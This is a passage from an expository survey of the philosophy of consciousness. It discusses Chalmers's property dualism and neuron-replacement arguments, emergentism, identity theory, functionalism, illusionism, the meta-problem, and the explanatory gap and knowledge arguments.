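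Chalmers begins from the usual property-dualist position, that a physical copy of the person at the stove would feel the same burning by natural but not by metaphysical necessity. In an image he borrows from the philosopher Saul Kripke, God settles every physical fact about the world and still has to decide which experiences will go with those facts. Chalmers suspects that many self-described physicalists already believe something like this. They say that the mind "arises from" the brain, but nobody says that learning arises from the brain, because learning is something the brain does.

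Chalmers proposes treating experience as a basic property and working out the laws that govern it. Physicists already treat mass, charge and space-time as basic, using them to explain many things without explaining them in terms of anything simpler. In the nineteenth century, after physicists failed to explain electricity and magnetism by mechanical principles they already understood, James Clerk Maxwell and others added electric charge and electromagnetic forces to what physics treats as basic and worked out their laws. Chalmers also allows that the new basic properties might be "protophenomenal", meaning that they are not experiences themselves but together give rise to experience, though he admits that it is hard to imagine what they would be like. He calls his position naturalistic dualism because he thinks experience is a natural phenomenon that obeys laws.

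The comparison with electromagnetism is imperfect because Maxwell's laws changed physicists' predictions about the motion of bodies, which anyone could check, whereas Chalmers's psychophysical laws change no physical predictions. He regards this as a strength because it keeps his dualism from conflicting with physics. But it also means that no measurement of matter could confirm the laws, so he has to rely on his own experience, other people's reports and considerations such as simplicity. He accepts that any theory of this kind will remain partly speculative.

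Chalmers proposes three principles. According to the principle of structural coherence, the structure of experience matches the structure of the information the brain makes available for controlling behavior. For example, the colors we see vary in hue, saturation and intensity, and the visual system analyzes light along three corresponding axes. If the principle is true, a scientist could work out the structure of an animal's experience from its brain, but not the quality of a sensation of red, because that quality is not a matter of structure.

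According to the principle of organizational invariance, two systems with the same detailed functional organization have the same experiences, whatever they are made of. Chalmers thinks neither of these principles is a basic law, because both involve high-level notions such as organization. As a basic law, he suggests that information has two aspects, one physical and one experiential. He uses "information" roughly as the engineer Claude Shannon did, to mean a state from a range of alternatives whose differences have effects further along a causal path. Many things besides brains have such states. Chalmers suggests that a thermostat might have maximally simple experiences, though he leaves the question open and describes the proposal as "more of an idea than a theory."

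### Replacing a brain one neuron at a time

Chalmers (1995) gives a more developed argument for organizational invariance in *Absent Qualia, Fading Qualia, Dancing Qualia*. He describes a functional organization as a set of parts, a set of possible states for each part, and rules for how each state depends on earlier states and outside inputs. The description does not mention what the parts are made of. He requires enough detail to determine how the whole system would behave in any situation, and he thinks a description of every nerve cell would probably provide it.

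Many philosophers doubt that having the same organization as a brain is enough for experience. Ned Block pointed out that the population of China could in principle copy that organization, with people taking the place of neurons, and found it bizarre to think the result would be a group mind. John Searle said the same of a system of water pipes. Chalmers replies that it is just as surprising that a hundred billion neurons produce experience, and yet they do. He grants that a copy without experience is conceivable, but asks whether one could exist under the actual laws of nature.

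Suppose a robot has a silicon chip for each of Chalmers's neurons, connected so that the whole has exactly his organization, but has no experience. Chalmers himself is at a basketball game, with bright uniforms in front of him, a roaring crowd and a throbbing headache. Surgeons replace his neurons one at a time with chips that respond to every input exactly as the neurons did, until no neurons are left. His behavior never changes, because his organization never changes. Yet he starts with vivid experience and ends up as a copy of the robot, with none.

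His experience might vanish all at once when the surgeons replace one particular neuron. But they could replace even smaller parts at each step, and then a few molecules would make the difference between a vivid scene and nothing. Chalmers finds this very hard to believe, because the known laws of nature do not contain sudden jumps of this kind.

Alternatively, his experience might fade. Halfway through the series, someone Chalmers calls Joe would see tepid pink where Chalmers saw bright red and hear a distant rumble in place of the roar. Joe still complains about the noise and admires the bright uniforms, and his brain's processes of judgment match what he says. He is rational and attentive, but wrong about nearly everything he is experiencing. Chalmers thinks it far more plausible that Joe's experience has not faded at all, in which case the robot is conscious too.

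Searle imagined a different outcome, in which the patient realizes he is going blind and tries to cry out, but hears his own voice calmly reporting a red object. Chalmers answers that this horrified thought could not occur anywhere in the brain. The remaining neurons are doing exactly what they did when the patient was enjoying the game, and Searle presumably doesn't want to say that the chips are thinking it.

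The fading argument does not rule out a silicon copy that sees blue where Chalmers sees red, so he adds a second argument, from "dancing qualia". Red and blue are too different for anyone to get from one to the other in ten unnoticeable steps. So somewhere in the series there must be two systems that differ in no more than a tenth of their parts but have noticeably different experiences. Surgeons could install the silicon version of that tenth in Chalmers's head as a backup circuit, with a switch. Each time someone flipped the switch, the apple on his desk would change between looking red and looking blue to him. Yet he could not notice the change, even while staring at the apple, because his brain would process everything just as before. Chalmers concludes that the copy must see red as well. He concedes that the argument does not rule out differences in shade too slight to notice.

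Chalmers assumes, among other things, that a chip could do everything that a neuron does. If no chip could, silicon copies would be impossible, but the principle would still apply to any copies that are possible. He also assumes that rational people who are paying attention are generally right about their own experience. Some patients who have lost their sight insist that they can see, but Chalmers says that their reasoning is impaired, whereas Joe's works perfectly. *How to resist the Fading Qualia Argument* (Mogensen, 2025) reports a good objection that Block made to this in 2023. Block objected that Joe's introspection seems to be failing badly, and that saying nothing is wrong with him because his organization is normal takes for granted that organization is what matters.

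Mogensen objects to the assumption that experience must either fade or suddenly disappear. If admirers of a bronze statue of Aristotle replace it with gold bit by bit, keeping its shape, at some stage it is indeterminate whether there is still a bronze of Aristotle on the pedestal. But there is clearly never a bronze of anyone else. Suppose, similarly, that Chalmers's experience at the game is a certain pattern of brain activity. As chips replace his neurons, it becomes indeterminate whether the pattern is still one of *brain* activity, and therefore whether he has the original vivid experience. But he never has a fainter one. Nobody in the series is then definitely conscious and badly mistaken about what he feels, and no single neuron's replacement definitely ends the experience.

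For this to work, Mogensen has to suppose that no part of the brain activity behind an experience produces any experience except as part of the whole. Otherwise the surgeons could replace only the neurons that handle vision, leaving someone who definitely hears the crowd and definitely sees nothing, but is sure that he sees the players. He also has to accept that there can be borderline cases of consciousness, an idea that Chalmers and many others find unintelligible. Mogensen replies that evolution led from single cells to human beings by tiny steps, and that a sharp line between the unconscious and the conscious somewhere along the way seems incredible.

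Mogensen's reply helps Chalmers's physicalist opponents more than his property dualist ones. A physicalist who thinks that experience is a kind of brain activity can easily accept borderline cases, because the word "brain" has no precise limits. A property dualist would need a basic law of nature that applies to brains and is indeterminate for things that are half brain and half silicon, and no known basic law is like that. The replacement argument is therefore strongest for someone who already believes in basic psychophysical laws and wants to know what they could be. It can't show that such laws exist, and Chalmers doesn't claim that it does. Even if he is right that the same organization always brings the same experience, a physicalist could say that this is because experience is nothing over and above the organization.

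### Emergent property dualism

Chalmers treats experience as a fundamental property, like mass and charge. An older form of property dualism treats it as appearing only when matter reaches a certain complexity. The British emergentists, including Samuel Alexander, C. Lloyd Morgan and C. D. Broad, developed this view in the early twentieth century. Broad's *The Mind and Its Place in Nature* (1925) ends with a survey of seventeen possible theories of mind and matter. Chalmers writes in *Consciousness and its Place in Nature* that only three remained by the end, and that mentality is an emergent characteristic in all of them.

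Scientists often use "emergence" in a weaker sense than Broad did. A programmer can give simulated birds a few simple rules and be surprised when they form a flock, but anyone who knew the position of every bird at every moment could deduce that they were flocking. Broad meant that even someone who knew all the facts about a system's parts and their arrangement could not deduce its emergent properties. Kim notes that Broad still accepted that two physically identical systems will have the same emergent properties. On Broad's view, as on Chalmers's, some properties depend on the physical facts in a regular way but cannot be deduced from them. Chalmers counts Broad's view as a variety of property dualism because it too requires new basic laws.

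The two views can also agree about when experience appeared. Chalmers thinks that psychophysical laws have always existed, but that perhaps nothing in the early universe met their conditions. If so, experience began when suitable systems evolved, as an emergentist would also say. The two views differ more clearly about causation. An emergentist can hold that once experience appears, it has powers that do not derive from those of the particles. On this view, the pain of a burn may move the hand in a way that nobody could have predicted from the physics of the body's parts. The American philosopher Timothy O'Connor defends this kind of emergentism. It gives experience the role in behavior that common sense assigns to it, but it requires denying that physical causes are sufficient for everything that happens in the brain.

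### Loose ends in the laws of nature

The philosopher Herbert Feigl (1958) gave critics of psychophysical laws a name for them, "nomological danglers" ("nomological" means "to do with laws"). As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy explains, such laws would be brute facts added to an otherwise integrated body of physical law. Deleting the law that connects nerve activity with pain, for example, would leave every equation in physics unchanged.

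Chalmers replies that explanation has to stop somewhere. Newton's opponents asked how one body could pull on another far away, and physicists came to accept the law of gravitation without an answer. Critics who demand a further connection between brain and experience, beyond the law itself, are asking for something we don't have in physics either. He also doesn't think Ockham's razor, the rule against multiplying entities without necessity, helps his critics, because he believes he has shown the necessity.

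This is a fair answer to the complaint that the laws are unexplained, but the laws may also be too complicated. The physicalist J. J. C. Smart, who took up Feigl's phrase in 1959, could not believe that a basic law would involve a configuration of billions of neurons. The basic laws of physics are about simple things such as charge and distance. Chalmers agrees that basic laws should be simple, so he looks for one that would explain organizational invariance. But his only candidate is the two-aspect theory of information, which is unfinished, so he has not yet answered Smart's objection.

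A physicalist can avoid the extra laws by identifying pain with some physical or functional state, because nothing needs a law to connect it with itself. Melnyk argues that the evidence favors this option, since it fits the same observed correlations with fewer basic laws. Kim objects that identities explain nothing and only let us redescribe what we have already explained. Chalmers adds that if nobody can derive the identity from the physical facts, the physicalist must also accept it as a basic principle, merely calling it a necessity instead of a law. Feigl's objection therefore gives physicalists an advantage only if they can make sense of the identity.

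### Why only in brains?

Paul Churchland argued in his textbook *Matter and Consciousness* that the comparison with electromagnetism counts against property dualism. Electric charge is found at every level of nature, from subatomic particles up, whereas mental properties, as far as anyone can tell, appear only in large, intricately organized systems that took billions of years to evolve. Mental properties therefore look like products of organization rather than fundamental properties.

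Chalmers recognizes the force of this objection, remarking that "most fundamental properties are more evenly spread." This is one of his reasons for taking seriously the idea that all information has an experiential aspect. If thermostats have experience, then Churchland's premise that experience is confined to brains is false. But most people find this idea incredible, and nobody knows how to test it. Protophenomenal properties would also be present everywhere, without requiring thermostats to feel anything, but someone would have to explain how these properties combine to form a pain.

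A property dualist who wants to hold that experience is rare can coherently say that a basic law may have conditions that are seldom met. But those conditions would have to involve the intricate organization of a nervous system, so Smart's complaint about complexity would apply again. Broad's followers can agree with Churchland that experience is not elemental. They hold that it is new, and that no one could have predicted it even with full knowledge of the parts.

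### The lack of other examples

Emergentists once thought they had plenty of examples. Broad believed that the properties of chemical compounds were probably emergent, because nobody in 1925 could deduce them from the properties of the separate elements. Within a few years, physicists were using quantum mechanics to explain how atoms bond. Many people also thought that living things required an irreducible vital force, but biologists now explain growth and reproduction without one. Searle has suggested liquidity as a parallel to experience, since water molecules cause water to be liquid and no one is a dualist about liquids. Chalmers answers that liquidity is nothing beyond the molecules moving in the right way, so a non-liquid duplicate makes no sense. Experience is now the only widely supported candidate for strong emergence, and a critic may reasonably expect that science will eventually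 explain it too.

Chalmers thinks this expectation rests on a bad comparison. Those who believed in a vital force doubted that any physical mechanism could do what living things do, and biochemists showed that they were wrong. But someone can accept that a physical mechanism could do everything a person in pain does and still not know why it hurts. Chalmers also explains why nothing else should lack a physical explanation. We learn about the weather and living things through light, sound and other physical signals, so if physics is closed, anything we learn about this way should have a physical explanation. We know about our own experience without such signals, so it may be the one exception.

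This defense works better for Chalmers than for an emergentist like O'Connor. If experience has no effect on the physical world, we should expect it to be absent from everything scientists have measured. But the new causal powers that emergentists posit would make a measurable difference, because some neurons would fire when the physics of their parts implied that they should not. The emergentist therefore can't excuse the lack of other examples by saying that experience is hidden from outside observers, and needs evidence from the brain itself.

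## Physicalism and illusionism

A physicalist can accept every correlation between brain and experience that Chalmers wants to turn into a basic law. For example, whenever a certain pattern of nerve activity occurs in someone's brain, that person feels a burn. Physicalists think the simplest explanation is that there is only one event, which the person feels and a neuroscientist could measure.

### Pain as a brain process

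In the 1950s many physicalists were behaviorists, who took talk about the mind to be talk about what people do or would do. The British philosopher U. T. Place, in *Is Consciousness a Brain Process?* (1956), accepted this account of knowing and wanting but doubted that it would work for pains and mental images, which seem to be inner processes. He suggested that they are processes in the brain. Nearly everyone at the time thought this was logically impossible, because "pain" doesn't mean the same as any description of nerve cells.

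Place answered by distinguishing two uses of "is". "A square is an equilateral rectangle" is true by definition, whereas we have to look at the table to find out whether "His table is an old packing case" is true. The two descriptions in the table sentence differ in meaning, and someone could without contradiction have a table but no packing case, yet here both describe the same object. Place thought that "consciousness is a brain process" might be true in the way that the sentence about the table is.

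Place's closest parallel was lightning, which is a motion of electric charges. However closely we look at a flash, we never see the charges, just as we never find nerve impulses by attending to a pain. Place argued that we count two sets of observations as observations of one event when the scientific set explains the everyday one. Correlation is not enough, because tides vary with the phases of the moon without being phases of the moon. A discharge through the air explains why people report a flash, and brain processes would similarly have to explain what people report about their experiences.

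Place thought that this looks impossible only because of a mistake he called the phenomenological fallacy. For example, someone who has stared at a bright red patch may then see a green after-image. According to Place, when they report it, they are only saying that they are having the sort of experience they normally have when looking at a patch of green light. That experience need not itself be green, so the absence of anything green in front of them or in their brain doesn't show that there is a green thing in a non-physical mind.

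According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Mind/Brain Identity Theory*, J. J. C. Smart found that he could not refute Place and soon accepted his view. In *Sensations and brain processes*, Smart (1959) insisted on identity in the strict sense, in which the Morning Star is the Evening Star. Both names refer to Venus, though people used them for centuries without knowing that they referred to the same planet.

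Smart saw that this example also suggests an objection, which he considered the strongest he had to face. People identify Venus by one property in the morning and another in the evening. If a pain is a brain process, it may likewise need two properties, a physical one that a neuroscientist detects and a felt one by which the sufferer knows it is a pain, and that would be property dualism. Smart replied that when we report a sensation we do not mention any felt property. "I see an orange after-image" means roughly that something is going on in me which is like what goes on when I really see an orange. He called these words "topic-neutral" because they leave open whether the thing going on is physical. Similarly, a person who says that someone is in the room may be reporting the doctor's presence without ever having heard of doctors.

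The reply works only if people can tell that two things are alike without being able to say in what respect, and Smart admitted that he wasn't sure they can. A property dualist will say that today's burn and last year's are alike in an obvious respect, namely that both hurt in the same way.

### The appeal to simplicity

Smart thought that no experiment could decide between his theory and epiphenomenalism, because both fit the same observations. He compared epiphenomenalism to the nineteenth-century naturalist Philip Gosse's proposal that God created the earth about six thousand years ago, complete with fossils and eroded cliffs, as if it were much older. No evidence could refute Gosse's theory, but it does not explain why the fossils are as they are, and we would have to accept millions of such unexplained facts. Smart thought that dualists likewise ask us to accept their psychophysical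 laws without explanation.

The comparison is a little unfair to Chalmers, who hopes to find a few simple laws, whereas Gosse needed a separate unexplained fact for every bone. In Smart's argument, simplicity favors the identity theory only if no good philosophical argument forces us to accept dualism, and most dualists believe they have such an argument. But Smart does show that dualists need one, because the correlations between brain and experience alone give no reason to prefer their view.

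### Functionalism

In the 1960s the American philosopher Hilary Putnam raised a different difficulty. If pain is one particular kind of brain process, then nothing can be in pain without that process. But an octopus has a very different nervous system from ours, with most of its nerve cells in its arms, and an injured octopus may well be in pain. Identifying pain with a human brain process therefore seems too narrow, like defining clocks as things that have pendulums.

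This is the multiple realizability of pain, and it does not by itself help the dualist, as the example of hurricanes showed. An identity theorist can say that pain is one process in people and another in octopuses. But that leaves open what makes both processes pain. Functionalists answer that they have the same causal role. Roughly, pain is the state that injury typically causes and that makes a creature distressed, eager for the state to end and protective of the injured part.

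This definition seems circular, because being distressed and being eager are themselves mental states. David Lewis showed how to avoid the problem. We first write down everything that common sense says about how mental states arise from stimuli, affect one another and lead to behavior. We then replace each mental word with a variable, which turns the theory into a description T(*s*₁, …, *s*ₙ) of a network of states, in which *s*₁ stands where "pain" stood. A creature is in pain if and only if there are states *s*₁, …, *s*ₙ that fit the description T and the creature is in *s*₁. The right-hand side of this definition contains no mental words. Lewis identified pain with whatever state fills the role in a given kind of creature, which makes him an identity theorist too. Other functionalists identify it with the more abstract property of having some state that fills the role.

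Functionalism is not strictly a form of physicalism, since a state of an immaterial soul could in principle fill the role of pain. Physicalists add that physical states fill this role in every creature we know of, relying on the claim that physical events have sufficient physical causes.

Dualists usually object that something could have a state with the right functional role without feeling anything, and they cite cases like Block's nation of people imitating neurons. Chalmers holds that systems with the same fine-grained functional organization have the same experiences, but he considers this principle of organizational invariance only a law of nature. A functionalist has to defend the stronger claim that being in pain is nothing more than having a state with the right causes and effects.

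### The record of past explanations

Smart was also impressed by how much science had already explained. Organisms increasingly looked like physical and chemical mechanisms, and experience seemed to be the only exception. Many physicalists expect this exception to disappear, as the supposed need for a vital force did.

Chalmers rejected the comparison with life and heredity, because the questions about them were only about structure and function. Dennett answered by imagining a vitalist who accepts that biochemists have explained reproduction, growth and self-repair, but complains that they have not explained life itself. We would think she had failed to notice that life consists of such activities, and Dennett thought that Chalmers had made the same mistake about consciousness.

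The vitalist, though, can't point to anything biochemists have left out, whereas someone with a burned hand seems able to point to the pain. So the historical record is only moderately good evidence for physicalism. People have often been bad at predicting what a physical theory could explain, so we have reason to distrust our feeling that none could explain pain. But we can't learn from the record whether pain consists in what it does.

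### A priori and a posteriori physicalists

Physicalists disagree about whether an ideal reasoner who knew every physical fact about the person at the stove could work out that the person is in pain. A priori physicalists say she could, just as she could work out from the motion of the air that there is a hurricane. A posteriori physicalists say she could not, although they hold that the physical facts metaphysically necessitate the pain.

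An a priori physicalist therefore has to show that once we know what the brain does and how it does it, there is nothing left to know about experience. Lewis's definition would achieve this if it captured what we mean by "pain". Smart's topic-neutral account of what we report would too, which puts him close to a priori physicalism even though he considered the identity itself a discovery. But almost everyone feels that there would be something left to know.

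A posteriori physicalists can grant that feeling. They usually compare pain with water. Chemists had to investigate to find out that water is H2O, yet nothing could have been H2O without being water. But the comparison is imperfect. The ideal reasoner could deduce where the water was if she knew where all the H2O was, how it behaved, and that we use "water" for the stuff that fills lakes and falls as rain. A posteriori physicalists say that no such deduction is possible for pain. They therefore have to explain why the physical facts could necessitate experience when no amount of reasoning could reveal that they do, and most of them look for the explanation in the special concepts we use to think about our own experiences.

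Many physicalists say that the feel of a pain is real, but that we are wrong to think of it as private or indescribable. Frankish (2016), in *Illusionism as a Theory of Consciousness*, thinks this position is unstable. He argues that if anything is left of the feel without those features, these physicalists still have to explain it in physical terms. Otherwise, they have explained only why we believe that our experiences have a feel, and he thinks they should say so openly.

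### Experience as an illusion

Frankish introduces illusionism, his own view, with the example of a performer who seems to bend spoons with his mind. Most of us would assume that it was a trick and try to find out how he did it, rather than rewrite physics to allow for psychic forces or try to show that he really bends the spoons using a known force, such as electromagnetism. Frankish compares dualists to people who would rewrite physics and most physicalists to people who would look for a known force, while illusionists treat experience as a trick.

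Illusionists believe that phenomenal consciousness does not exist and that introspection misleads us into thinking it does. They accept that a burn sets off nerve signals, distress and a strong urge to pull away. They think the brain keeps track of these complicated states by representing them as one simple quality of hurting, and that nothing in the brain has that quality. Dennett compared this to a computer screen. Dragging a picture of a document into a picture of a folder is a good way to control the computer, even though there are no folders inside it.

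Another comparison is with an open frame built by the psychologist Richard Gregory. From one angle it looks like a solid triangle whose corners could not join in three-dimensional space, but from any other angle it is clearly an open frame. The sensible question is why the frame looks like an impossible triangle from that one angle, not how such a triangle can exist. Illusionists want to ask the same kind of question about pain.

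Frankish gives two main reasons for suspecting an illusion. The first is that when something resists physical explanation and shows up from only one point of view, the likeliest explanation is usually that it isn't there. Dualists often stress that experience has these features. The second is that introspection is known to be unreliable about some things, and we have no independent way to check it, as we can check our eyesight with a ruler. Most people believe they see their whole surroundings in detail, but experiments show that they miss large changes in a scene. This second reason shows that we can be wrong about how much we experience, but it doesn't show that we can be wrong about experiencing anything at all.

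Some philosophers reject qualia but accept that experiences occur and differ in quality. Manzotti and Perconti (2026) take this view in *Quining qualia again*. They give ten arguments against qualia, by which they mean properties of experience that are intrinsic, private, impossible to describe and immediately known to introspection. They ask, for instance, what would count as finding a quale if every mechanism a neuroscientist identifies is treated as merely accompanying it. On their view, the yellow someone sees when looking at a banana is the banana's own yellow, standing in a physical relation to a living body, and there is no second, inner yellow.

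Chalmers has argued that moderate views like this one do not remove the main difficulty. A dualist can give up the claim that experience is intrinsic or indescribable and still ask why there is anything it is like to have a brain. To avoid that question, illusionists have to deny that there is anything it is like, at least in Chalmers's sense. Kammerer discusses the resulting problem of definition in *Defining consciousness and denying its existence* (2025). If illusionists define consciousness as something mysterious, they may be attacking a view that their opponents don't hold, and if they define it innocently, it seems absurd to deny that it exists. He advises them to accept the supposedly innocent definition and still deny that consciousness, so defined, exists.

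### The meta-problem

If experience is an illusion, someone has to explain why we are all subject to it. Chalmers (2018), in *The Meta-Problem of Consciousness*, proposes a more neutral version of this task, which he calls the meta-problem: explaining why people think consciousness is hard to explain. People say that it could not be physical, that a color-blind scientist would be missing something, or that your red might be my green. These remarks are behavior, so brain scientists should be able to explain them as they explain any other behavior, whether or not the remarks are true.

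There are many proposals for why the mind seems separate from matter. Andy Clark and his colleagues suggested in 2019 that the brain treats some of its conclusions, such as "red" or "pain", as nearly certain, while constantly revising its beliefs about their causes in the world. It therefore comes to treat redness and pain as things in their own right. In *Wanting to Be Understood Explains the Meta-Problem of Consciousness* (2025), Fernando, Banarse and Osindero say that this leaves out the social side. They think people have an inborn desire to make others understand their experiences, and that this desire is bound to be frustrated. The optic nerve carries around ten million bits of information per second, but we can report only a few hundred, so no description can reproduce what we see. On their view, we mistake this limit for a gulf between mind and matter.

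This proposal may explain why experience is hard to put into words, but it explains less well why experience seems non-physical. We can't fully describe a face or a coastline either, and neither seems immaterial. Fernando and colleagues are not illusionists, because they think there is more to seeing pink than judging that one sees it. Papineau (2019), in *Response to Chalmers' 'The Meta-Problem of Consciousness'*, agrees that explaining these intuitions is the key to the subject, but finds it implausible that they come from the gap between our physical and phenomenal concepts. White (2021), in *The Hard Problem Isn't Getting Any Easier*, doubts that any of this will settle much. He argues that dualists and physicalists can each explain why people say these things, and that we have no way of telling whose explanation is correct.

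### The debunking argument

Illusionists are more hopeful, because they think that a solution would undermine the evidence for dualism. Their argument runs roughly as follows.

1. There is a full explanation of why people judge that they have non-physical experiences, and it does not mention any non-physical experience.
2. If the full explanation of a judgment is independent of the thing judged to exist, the judgment is no evidence that the thing exists.
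3. So people's judgments that they have non-physical experiences are no evidence for dualism.

We reason this way in other cases. If weather balloons and mistaken witnesses explain every report of an alien spacecraft, the reports give us no reason to believe in aliens. Alien spacecraft might still exist, and the argument does not prove that dualism is false either. But it would leave dualists with very little support for their view, because they rely on judgments about experience at almost every step.

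Interactionists can reject the first premise. If non-physical pain helps to cause what people say about pain, an explanation that leaves it out is incomplete. Many property dualists cannot give this reply, because they accept that physical causes are sufficient for everything the body does, including speaking and writing about dualism. They are committed to there being a full physical explanation of what people say about pain, although nobody has found it yet.

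Chalmers, who is in this position, offers several replies to the argument. One is that an experience is part of a person's belief about it, so a zombie could say "I am in pain" but could not have the same belief. In reply to the second premise, he argues that my direct acquaintance with my pain justifies my belief that I am in pain, regardless of what caused the belief. Frankish objects that the brain has to represent an experience before anyone can think or talk about it, and any process of representation can go wrong. So even if direct acquaintance is infallible, the beliefs that a person acts on and reports could never have the same certainty.

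Chalmers also points out that "independent" is ambiguous. A physicist could explain my belief that there is a table in front of me in terms of particles and light, without using the word "table". The belief is still well founded, because those particles make up the table. This is a good point, but it helps physicalists more than dualists. If pain is a brain process, an explanation in terms of brain processes includes the pain under another name. A property dualist can't say this about a property that is something over and above the brain processes and doesn't affect them.

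Chalmers admits some discomfort remains. If a person's brain would have produced the same words about consciousness without any consciousness, the words seem to be true only by luck. The writer Eliezer Yudkowsky complains that, on this theory, Chalmers's papers "just happen to be perfectly right, by a separate and additional miracle." Chalmers can answer that the psychophysical laws guarantee the match between words and experience, but then it seems lucky that those laws hold.

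### Is an illusion of pain already painful?

Many people think illusionism refutes itself. *From cacophony to hierarchy* (2026) contains a recent version of the objection, which is that the impression of being in pain is already an experience. A straight stick can look bent in water, but on this view anyone who seems to themselves to be in agony really is in agony.

Illusionists reply that this depends on what "seem" means. If it means having an experience that feels like agony, then the agony is real. But they use it to mean that the brain represents itself as being in a state with a certain awful quality, which it could do without having any such quality, as a novel can describe a dragon without containing one. *From cacophony to hierarchy* credits the objection to Chalmers, but Chalmers sides with the illusionists on this point. People who wrongly believe that they see every corner of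 a room in detail have made a false judgment, with no extra, detailed experience that makes it seem so. He sees no contradiction in supposing that all our judgments about experience are like that.

Chalmers thinks that illusionism is coherent but false, because people sometimes feel pain, and if illusionism were true, nobody ever would. An illusionist will answer that obvious claims can be false, and that illusionism predicts we will find this one obvious. Chalmers agrees that it predicts this, but he says his evidence is the fact that people feel pain, not that he finds it obvious.

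Kammerer, in *Can you believe it?*, tries to explain why illusionism is so much harder to accept than the existence of other illusions. Someone who has measured two lines can easily believe that they are the same length though they still look different, but it is hard even to imagine that a toothache doesn't really hurt. In *House of Mirrors*, he calls his solution Meta-Cartesianism. As Manzotti and Perconti summarize it, introspection represents what it delivers as basic evidence that presents itself to us directly. We would then be unable to see how such evidence could mislead us, even if it did. If Kammerer is right, our incredulity is not a good reason to reject illusionism, but it isn't a reason to accept it either, since a person who really felt pain would be just as incredulous.

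Even if Chalmers's argument succeeds, it refutes only illusionists. Place and Smart never doubted that people feel pain. They have to explain how pain could be nothing more than nerve cells firing, when even a complete description of the nerve cells would seem to leave out the feeling of pain.

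## The explanatory gap and the knowledge argument

Leibniz described this difficulty long before anyone knew about nerve cells, by imagining a thinking machine as large as a mill. As Lodge (2014) explains, the passage moves from a claim about explanation, that shapes, sizes and motions cannot account for perception, to a claim about what exists, that perception belongs to simple substances and not to machines.

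Leibniz needed a further premise to get from one claim to the other. One candidate was the unity of the perceiver. In the preface to his *New Essays*, he relied on another, that God would not create arbitrary and inexplicable connections in nature. On this principle, if nothing about matter makes perception intelligible, matter does not perceive. Few philosophers today would appeal to God in this way, so those who argue that experience is non-physical because physics can't explain it need a different premise.

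### Nagel's bat

In *What is it like to be a bat?*, Nagel (1974) declined to take this step. Most bats find their way by shrieking and listening for the echoes. A zoologist could learn exactly how a bat's brain compares the shrieks with their echoes and still find it hard to say what perceiving the world this way is like for the bat. A person who imagines hanging upside down in an attic all day and catching insects in their mouth learns only what it would be like for a human being to behave like a bat.

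Nagel's argument is about points of view, and bats are just a vivid example. Scientists usually get closer to the nature of a thing by relying less on how it appears to human senses. A Martian who could not see might understand lightning as well as we do, because lightning is more than the flash we see. But the feel of a burn is what the burn is like for the person burned. If a scientist leaves that person's point of view behind, Nagel thinks, they move further away from what they wanted to understand.

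Nagel nevertheless warned that it would be a mistake to conclude that physicalism is false, and concluded only that we have no idea how it could be true. He objected to comparisons with lightning, such as Place's, by arguing that we understand the claim that one thing is another only when we have at least a rough idea of how two very different descriptions could refer to the same thing. He thought we have such an idea for lightning but not for pain.

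### Levine's explanatory gap

The American philosopher Joseph Levine gave the problem its usual name. Levine (1983), in *Materialism and Qualia*, compares two statements:

- Heat is the motion of molecules.
- Pain is the firing of C-fibers.

C-fibers are thin nerve fibers that carry pain signals, and philosophers use them as a stand-in for whatever nerve activity turns out to go with pain.

Before anyone knew what heat was, people thought of it as whatever makes the mercury in a thermometer expand, makes some gases rise and produces sensations of warmth. Physics and chemistry show how moving molecules could do these things. Our notion of heat was only the notion of something that plays this role, so once we know how the molecules play it, there is nothing more to understand. Levine treats the question of why moving molecules should feel warm as a question about a sensation, which belongs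 with the problem of pain.

Pain also has a causal role. When sharp metal pierces the skin, it excites nerve endings, which excite the C-fibers, which set off movements that prevent further damage. Levine agrees that this explains something important about pain. But our concept of pain also includes how it feels, and nothing about the firing of C-fibers makes it fit that feeling better than another. Similarly, a scientist can describe what happens in the visual system when someone looks at a ripe apple or a cucumber, but we can just as easily imagine each process accompanied by the other's color experience.

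Levine thinks functionalists face the same question, because we can still ask why a state that plays pain's functional role should feel the way pain does.

Levine considers the objection that some facts have no explanation. Nobody has derived the strength of gravity from more basic laws, yet few people feel that something is missing. He answers that we expect brute facts among the basic features of the universe, whereas experience occurs only in highly organized systems. Physicalists think that whatever happens in such systems is intelligible in terms of more basic physical processes, so they should not expect a new brute fact there. Levine admits that he has no theory of what makes something intelligible. His answer also applies only to physicalists, because Chalmers is willing to treat the connection between brain and experience as basic.

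The explanatory gap may prevent us from knowing what else can feel pain. Levine borrows David Lewis's example of aliens with a hydraulic nervous system, in which "D-valves" open where our C-fibers fire. When injured, the aliens behave just as we do. They are in pain if pain is the firing of C-fibers or the opening of D-valves, but not if it is the firing of C-fibers alone. Levine asks what evidence could decide between these hypotheses. If we knew which feature of C-fibers accounts for the feeling, we could check whether D-valves have it too. Without that knowledge, one of the two identities may be true and we could never find out which.

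Levine took much of his argument from Kripke, who had concluded that pain is not the firing of C-fibers. Levine thought this conclusion did not follow. He says his own argument shows only that physicalism leaves something important unexplained, not that physicalism is false.

Some physicalists doubt that even this much is a problem. Papineau points out that nobody could deduce from the physical facts alone that Tully (the Roman orator Cicero) had brown hair, because a person can understand the name without knowing how to pick him out by a physical description. It doesn't follow that Tully was non-physical. Papineau (2011) argues that the impression of a gap comes only from a stubborn conviction that dualism is true. On this view, people ask why nerve activity should feel like pain because they still think of the activity and the pain as two things.

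A dualist can reply that the comparison with Tully fails once we add more physical facts. Someone who knew how the name had passed from speaker to speaker could trace it back to one particular Roman and look at his hair. Tracing the history of the word "pain" might lead her to a kind of nerve activity, but it would not tell her how that activity feels. So the gap is unlike our ordinary ignorance of what a name refers to. Even so, Papineau is right that two truths can concern the same thing even when we cannot deduce one from the other.

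### What Mary learns

Jackson wanted an argument that would show more than this. Before introducing Mary, he described a man called Fred, who sorts ripe tomatoes into two heaps and, when someone shuffles them, sorts them into the same two heaps again. Fred says the heaps differ in color as much as yellow differs from blue. Scientists find that his eyes separate two groups of wavelengths that ours do not. We could learn everything about his eyes, brain and behavior and still want to know what the extra color looks like. If surgeons found a way to give everyone eyes like his, people would be excited to find out.

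Jackson thought this was a better objection to physicalism than Nagel's. He argued that we can have all the physical information about Fred and still not know about a property of his experience. This is different from not knowing what it is like to be Fred, which only Fred can know. Nagel's objection relies on our inability to imagine being a bat, but that should not trouble physicalists, because they make no special claims about how well people can imagine unfamiliar experiences.

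Mary's case makes the same point with ordinary colors. She lives in a black-and-white room and has learned everything physical about color vision from black-and-white books and television. Jackson (1986) gives the fullest version in *What Mary Didn't Know*, where "physical" covers everything in completed physics, chemistry and neurophysiology, and all the causal and functional facts that follow. The argument runs roughly as follows.

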